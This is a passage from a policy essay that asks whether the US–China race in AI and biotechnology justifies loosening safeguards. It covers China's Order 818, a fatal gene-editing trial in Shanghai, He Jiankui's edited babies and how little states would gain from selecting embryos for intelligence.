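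These uses depend on access to records, which governments control, and on officials being willing to correct their mistakes. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that scored claims for risk, and many families fell deep into debt. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch state remained accountable despite the software, but the victims waited years before anyone listened to them.

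The best argument for racing is that although AI may weaken accountability at home, losing would weaken it far more. Hong Kong shows how rule from Beijing can weaken it. After China imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020, the authorities jailed leading opposition politicians and rewrote the election rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand. A great power can also affect politics in countries it doesn't rule. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky found that sudden shifts in power between leading states had set off waves of political change elsewhere. Democracy spread after 1918, 1945 and 1991, while fascism gained admirers in the 1930s, when Germany was rising and the democracies were in a depression.

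This makes D, the harm from subjection, very high, but doesn't justify every measure a government takes in the name of the race. Suppose Chinese domination would destroy 100 units of accountability and a domestic surveillance programme would destroy 5. By the safeguard condition, the state should forgo the programme unless forgoing it would raise the chance of domination by more than five percentage points. Better codebreaking or missile defence might conceivably change the chance by that much, but reading Americans' messages in bulk almost certainly would not.

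The comparison is less favourable to racing if the race is won with superintelligence, because of the danger of a coup that Katzke and Futerman describe. Gunitsky's waves also depended partly on other countries copying the institutions of the side that had done well. If the United States beat China by adopting Chinese methods of control, other countries would have less reason to choose democracy.

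## Case reports from the biotechnology race

Bellafiore applies his argument to biotechnology as well as AI. In medicine, investigators can often establish who was harmed and what went wrong, which is rarely possible with lost skills or loneliness. A few cases can show whether rivalry between states contributed much to the harm, though not how common such harm is.

### What the American commission fears

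Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in 2022. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the commission concluded that the United States was falling behind China in key areas and had three years to respond. It pointed to China's recent success in AI-driven drug discovery and biomanufacturing, and to a 400-fold rise in Chinese spending on drug research over ten years. It also cited an industry survey in which 79 per cent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on firms in China for some of their manufacturing.

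To show what losing might mean, the commission imagined that researchers in Shanghai discover a cure for cancer and that China cuts off the supply during a crisis over Taiwan. American doctors have to ration the drug, and crowds demand that Washington abandon Taiwan. This is a more concrete picture of D, the loss from falling behind, than most advocates of racing give. But the danger comes from relying on a single supplier, and a government can reduce it without taking more risks with American patients, by stockpiling drugs and paying for factories elsewhere.

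The commission's main recommendation was to spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract private investment. It also wanted a national coordination office, simpler routes to market and fewer rules for familiar products. It proposed stopping companies that work with the security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers. Congress enacted a version of this in the defence act of December 2025, which restricts federal contracts involving listed biotechnology companies. That law may raise the cost of some drugs, but it doesn't remove any safeguards for patients.

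The commission doesn't accept Bellafiore's trade-off. It wrote that "innovation need not come at the cost of safety, security, and responsibility", and that the United States should not try to "out-China China". It could be wrong, since its job was to promote American biotechnology, which gave it a strong reason to play down the harms. Still, it makes the strongest case for this race of any official body, and it doesn't think that winning requires harming citizens.

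### Drexel's argument about norms

Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, is more worried about what people will do with human genes. In an essay in The New Atlantis, he points out that AI is good at finding patterns in long sequences such as DNA. He imagines combining this ability with in vitro gametogenesis, which makes eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin cells. Scientists have used it to breed healthy mice. If it worked in people, a couple could create hundreds of embryos and let an AI pick the one with the most promising genes. Drexel fears that China will do this first and so decide what the rest of the world regards as normal.

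Several of his facts are correct. In 2019 Chinese scientists reported putting a human gene involved in brain development into 11 macaques, of which only five survived. The survivors did better on a test of short-term memory, but the sample was very small, and their brains were no larger than usual. The People's Daily website praised the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, though it soon deleted the article.

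Other facts that Drexel cites support his conclusion less well than he suggests. He quotes a goal in China's 2021 five-year plan to improve the "quality" of the population at birth. There, the phrase directly follows a promise of better health care before and during pregnancy, and Chinese officials usually use it to mean fewer birth defects. That goal can still lead to coercion, as China's history of forced abortions shows, but it isn't a programme to breed cleverer children. The genetics company BGI did look for genes linked to high intelligence, but it has not produced a way to raise intelligence. Drexel also cites a 2021 Reuters investigation that found BGI had developed its prenatal test with the Chinese military. BGI says it developed the test alone.

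Drexel mentions that China imprisoned the scientist who edited the babies, but not that it then changed its criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone in China who implants a gene-edited human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. Drexel worries most about screening embryos for intelligence or for the risk of psychiatric disorders, and America is ahead of China in this practice. The companies he names as selling such screening, Heliospect Genomics and Orchid Health, are American. The United States has no federal law against choosing embryos this way, whereas China limits genetic testing of embryos to medical purposes.

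### How China speeds up clinical research

China has two routes for testing a new treatment on people. A company that wants to sell a drug needs permission from the national drug regulator before it begins a trial. But doctors at a major hospital can try some new therapies in investigator-initiated trials after a review by the hospital itself. According to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026), the number of these trials grew 11-fold between 2015 and 2023, to more than 1,000. McCarthy reports in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that in cell and gene therapy they have enrolled over 30,000 people, twice as many as the trials that the national regulator oversees. Other countries have similar routes, partly because companies see little profit in treating rare diseases.

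Premier Li Qiang signed new rules for this research on 28 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 May 2026. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), usually called Order 818, sets out the following steps:

1. Researchers must first show in laboratory and animal studies that the treatment is safe and effective.
2. Only hospitals in the top grade may run the trial, and two of the hospital's own committees, one scientific and one ethical, must approve it.
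3. The hospital notifies the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, within five working days of that approval. It doesn't have to wait for a reply, but the ministry has experts assess the trial and can halt it.
4. Nobody may charge the patients in a trial.
5. If the trial succeeds, the ministry can approve the treatment for use in suitable hospitals, which may then charge for it.

The last step saves the most time because the treatment never has to be registered as a drug. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says registration usually takes five to eight years. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025), by two Chinese academics, says approval under the new route takes at most 20 working days. This is too optimistic because the order sets no deadline for the experts who review the application. It gives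 the ministry five working days to send them the application and 15 to decide after receiving their opinion.

The order also tightened control by adding large fines and bringing scattered practices under one ministry. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that the ministry followed the order in April with draft rules to stop institutions profiting from experimental treatment. Competition with other countries was one of several motives. In Morgan Lewis' reading, Beijing mainly wanted patients to get treatments sooner, but also wanted Chinese inventors to develop their work at home instead of licensing it abroad.

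### A death in Shanghai

In March 2025, before the new rules applied, a six-year-old girl died after an experimental treatment at Xinhua Hospital, which is affiliated with the Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine. A single wrong letter in her DNA had caused Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare condition that was slowing her mental development. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* describes the syndrome as not life-threatening.

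Her parents approached Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at the university who worked on base editing, a form of gene editing that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. His team designed an editor for her mutation. Borrell (2026) recounts in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that doctors then injected trillions of viruses carrying the instructions for the editor into her spinal fluid. She would have been the first person to receive gene editing aimed at the brain.

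The public learned of her death 16 months later, from a joint investigation by the journal Science and the website Retraction Watch. The Shanghai authorities then held their own inquiry, and the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, published the findings in full in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). The following sequence of events draws on both investigations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The parents contact Qiu |
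| 21 December 2024 | Qiu's team submits a paper on its animal experiments to the journal Nature |
| 2 January 2025 | The hospital's ethics committee approves the trial without safety data it had asked for |
| February 2025 | The safety report on monkeys is ready; the parents sign the consent form |
| 24 March 2025 | Doctors inject the treatment |
| 31 March 2025 | The girl dies |
| 2 April 2025 | The ethics committee blames the therapy and calls for an end to the study |
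| September 2025 | A district health department fines the hospital about $3,600 |
| 18 February 2026 | Nature publishes the paper, which mentions neither the trial nor the death |
| 23 July 2026 | Science and Retraction Watch publish their investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | Shanghai announces its findings |

The ethics committee found that she had died of thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots form in the smallest blood vessels and damage organs such as the kidneys. The monkeys had already developed kidney and liver problems, according to Science. The Shanghai inquiry found that Qiu's team did not pass the monkey safety report to the doctor in charge of the trial in time, so nobody at the hospital acted on it. The consent form mentioned serious complications but did not draw attention to the risk of death. Science reviewed recordings in which Qiu had assured the family that there would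 be "no safety catastrophes".

The researchers concealed much from other scientists too. An early version of the paper included thanks to patients' families for their support, which the published version omitted. An editor at Nature told Retraction Watch (2026) that nobody had informed the journal of a planned human trial. The Shanghai inquiry found no invented data, but found that the paper described some methods inaccurately and failed to disclose conflicts of interest.

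Those conflicts involved large sums of money. The parents gave 5.34 million yuan, about $750,000, towards the research, most of it to the two companies that made the virus and tested it on animals. They also gave team members 1.06 million yuan in cash and presents, including 900,000 yuan to the paper's first author. The recipients have since returned or handed over these gifts. The university dismissed Qiu and the first author, and both are barred from state research projects for five years. Six other people received lesser penalties.

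### Rivalry, money or weak oversight

Weak oversight best explains the death. The committee had asked for the missing safety data, so it knew the evidence was incomplete, but it approved the trial anyway. The monkey report was ready about a month before the injection. Reading it would have taken an afternoon and need not have delayed the trial unless the results were bad, in which case the girl needed the delay. In this case p, the chance that a safeguard makes a country fall behind, was practically zero.

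Money made this worse. A researcher who has accepted 900,000 yuan from a patient's parents will find it hard to tell them that the treatment isn't ready. The usual commercial pressure to hurry a product to market didn't apply, though, because hardly anyone else could have used a treatment designed for one child's mutation. The team probably also wanted to be first. Borrell describes Qiu as one of several researchers around the world competing to make such custom treatments, though scientists compete for priority with colleagues at home as well as abroad.

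The Shanghai findings do not mention foreign competition. This is only weak evidence that rivalry played no part, because a city government was unlikely to blame national policy when it could blame two scientists and a committee. Rivalry may have contributed indirectly, by making officials reluctant to restrict a route that was producing results. McCarthy notes that China's share of new clinical trials worldwide rose from 1 per cent in 2009 to 32 per cent in 2025, almost level with the American share, and that the Chinese government may not want to slow down.

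An American case suggests that such deaths can happen without a rival state. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He too had a condition that was not killing him. Investigators later found that his consent form had left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment, and the institute's director had a financial stake in a company that could have profited. The failures were much the same as in Shanghai, although China was not a competitor in gene therapy at the time.

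Gelsinger's death also slowed research in the field for nearly a decade, according to Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026). If a careless trial can set a country back that long, a government that wants to win has a selfish reason to prevent one. The Shanghai death may have a smaller effect of this kind. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that two more deaths later came to light, in trials of treatments from HuidaGene and RiboX, and that two American lawmakers cited all three deaths in asking for closer scrutiny of Chinese data. Chinese companies earn much of their money by licensing drugs to Western firms, so they need foreign regulators to trust their results.

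Order 818 might have saved the girl, although Xinhua, a top-grade hospital with an ethics committee, could probably still have run the trial. The ministry would have heard about the trial within days of the approval on 2 January and would have had more than eleven weeks to stop it. The hospital would also have risked a larger fine, because the order's minimum for testing a treatment that animal studies have not shown to be safe is 500,000 yuan, about 20 times what Xinhua paid. But the order's ban on charging patients might not have covered the parents' payments, because they made them as donations.

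### Whether America has loosened its own rules

While the Shanghai team was preparing its trial, doctors in Philadelphia were treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a life-threatening metabolic disorder with a base editor made for him alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed and approved the plan in about a week. The whole project took about six months, and KJ improved. The Shanghai project took 20 months from the parents' first contact to the injection. The comparison isn't fair, because KJ's doctors were treating the liver, which is a much easier target than the brain. But the FDA's quick approval shows that national review needn't be slow.

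In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a new route for custom treatments like KJ's that could let companies win approval with evidence from a handful of patients. This loosens the rules, but they justified it by the needs of people with rare diseases, not by Chinese competition. A scheme from June 2025 fits the race argument better. It offers some companies a decision on a new drug in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, if the drug serves a national priority such as moving production to the United States. Faster reviews could let a dangerous drug through, but companies still have to run the same trials.

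Rivalry has also led American officials to add a protection. In June 2025 the FDA stopped new trials that sent Americans' cells to China and other hostile countries for genetic engineering, and said that some patients had not known where their cells were going. Like the lawmakers' request for scrutiny of Chinese data, this suited American companies as well as patients. The commission's proposal for simpler routes to market could become the clearest case of a protection given up to compete with China, depending on which products Congress exempts as familiar.

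### He Jiankui and the ban on edited babies

Qiu's treatment would have changed only the girl's own cells, whereas heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so the change passes to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child was born the next year. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, because the children's fathers carried the virus. The editing gave the children little benefit, since fertility clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing on HIV, and it risked unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

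In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court found that the three had acted for fame and wealth, and an earlier official inquiry had concluded that He raised his own money and evaded supervision. The American commission hints that the state was behind him by calling him "ostensibly rogue". Some of his earlier work did have government support, but if Beijing had wanted edited babies, it probably would not have jailed the scientist who made them.

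The technique has improved since. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University showed that the older method, which cuts through the DNA, often made an embryo lose part or all of a chromosome. In 2026 Columbia researchers tried base editing on human embryos. Base editing avoids that kind of cut, though it can still change the wrong DNA letter or miss some of an embryo's cells.

Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics, which hopes to edit embryos, has spoken of a "biological arms race". Another American company, Preventive, has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, who made a similar argument about AI. Like the AI companies, these firms would gain if governments believed in such a race. So far the money for edited babies has come mostly from private investors. A clinic that moves to a country with looser laws would be a problem even if the United States and China were not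 rivals.

The United States, China and Britain all still bar anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has done so since 2015 by forbidding the FDA to consider applications for such trials, a measure it has to renew every year. British law allows clinics to implant only embryos whose DNA nobody has altered, with one exception. Since 2015 it has allowed them to replace faulty mitochondria, under licence and case by case. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, so the change is heritable. By July 2025 eight healthy babies had been born this way.

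These bans seem to be good evidence against Bellafiore's trap. Two rivals have held back from the same technology for years without a treaty or inspections. China had a lead of sorts, since the only gene-edited children in the world were Chinese, and it responded by making the practice a crime.

But a state loses little by forgoing edited babies. In the terms of the game models, L (the advantage of racing alone) and D are both close to zero for embryo editing today, because no one knows how to edit an embryo to produce a better soldier or engineer. Almost any harm therefore makes restraint the best choice, as it did with biological weapons that had little military use. The bans show that rivalry doesn't push states into every technology that sounds powerful, but they don't show what Washington and Beijing would do if one of them found an edit that worked.

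He Jiankui's experiment is evidence against Drexel's fear about norms. China was first, and the experiment led to worldwide condemnation and stricter laws, including in China. Being first gives a country influence only if others want to copy what it did. They could want to copy a safe version, since many people condemned test-tube babies in 1978 and millions of couples later wanted one.

### Why enhancement makes a poor arms race

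Choosing among embryos is already legal in much of the United States, so its likely effect gives some idea of what a state could gain. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect. Companies add up these effects to score each embryo. In 2019 a team led by Shai Carmi of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem calculated that the embryo with the best score would have an IQ only about 2.5 points higher than the average embryo from the same parents. The team also tested scores for height on 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families.

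Scores have improved, and in 2024 Heliospect told customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points. If that is true, and 3 per cent of a country's children are born this way, roughly the share now born through fertility treatment in the United States, the average IQ of that year's children would rise by 0.03 × 6, or 0.18 points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

An advocate could reply that a state needs a few brilliant scientists, not a higher average. The effect on the number of very high scorers is indeed larger. On the usual scale, about 135 people in 100,000 have an IQ above 145, and a six-point rise in the average would increase that to about 466. But if only 3 per cent of children benefit, the national figure rises to about 145, or 7 per cent more. The state could probably find that many more by giving poor children better schools.

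Drexel's hundreds of embryos would help less than one might expect, because each improvement depends on finding a rarer embryo. If the best of ten is six points above average, the best of 100 would be about ten points above, and the best of 1,000 about 13. Repeated selection would be more powerful. Scientists could in principle make eggs and sperm from the best embryo, combine them with others and select again, completing several generations of breeding in a few years. Nobody has done this with human cells, and a child who differed that much from anyone alive might have problems that no score predicted.

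Even then, a state would have to wait, because a child conceived in 2027 will not finish a doctorate until about 2055, whereas leads in AI are measured in months. A government seems unlikely to accept much harm to its country's children for a scientific advantage in thirty years' time, when machines may be doing most of the science. The delay does give states one reason to race, since a country that started late could not catch up for a generation. But a late starter would also have years to see whether the method worked as the first enhanced children grew up.

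Changing adult soldiers would bring quicker results. The American commission warns that drone warfare will "seem quaint" beside genetically enhanced Chinese troops. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on soldiers to try to enhance their abilities, but he published no evidence. No country is known to have a gene therapy that makes a healthy adult stronger or cleverer in a way that would matter in battle, and extra strength would not make a soldier harder for a drone to kill.

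### What faster medicine is worth

Research that exposes people to risk may also lead to cures, often for the same people. Haseltine, in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, notes that gene and cell therapies now treat sickle cell disease, spinal muscular atrophy, haemophilia and several blood cancers. Fifteen years ago, families with those conditions had almost no options. He adds that earlier failures, some fatal, led to safeguards that made later cures possible.

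The safeguard condition therefore needs another term for medicine. A rule that prevents harm a is worth having if a is greater than pD + b, where b is the benefit patients lose by waiting. Suppose a treatment would save 100 lives a year and a new rule delays it by six months. Then b is 50 lives, even if no other country is competing. Patients' groups have made this argument against slow regulators since the early years of AIDS, and it is often a better reason for speed than competition with China.

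The size of b depends on the patient. KJ Muldoon might have died while his doctors waited for more evidence. The girl in Shanghai had milder symptoms than many with her condition and could have waited years for a safer treatment. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Science that he didn't want such experiments to stop, but that "it's so easy to be blinded by hope". A regulator can accept more risk when a disease is fatal, and neither country would lose the race by doing so.

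Medicine also differs from weapons because a rival's success can benefit a country's own citizens. When a Chinese laboratory develops a better cancer drug, American companies can license it and American patients can take it. The United States loses some jobs and profits and becomes more dependent on a country that might cut off the supply. But Americans with cancer are better off than if nobody had invented the drug.
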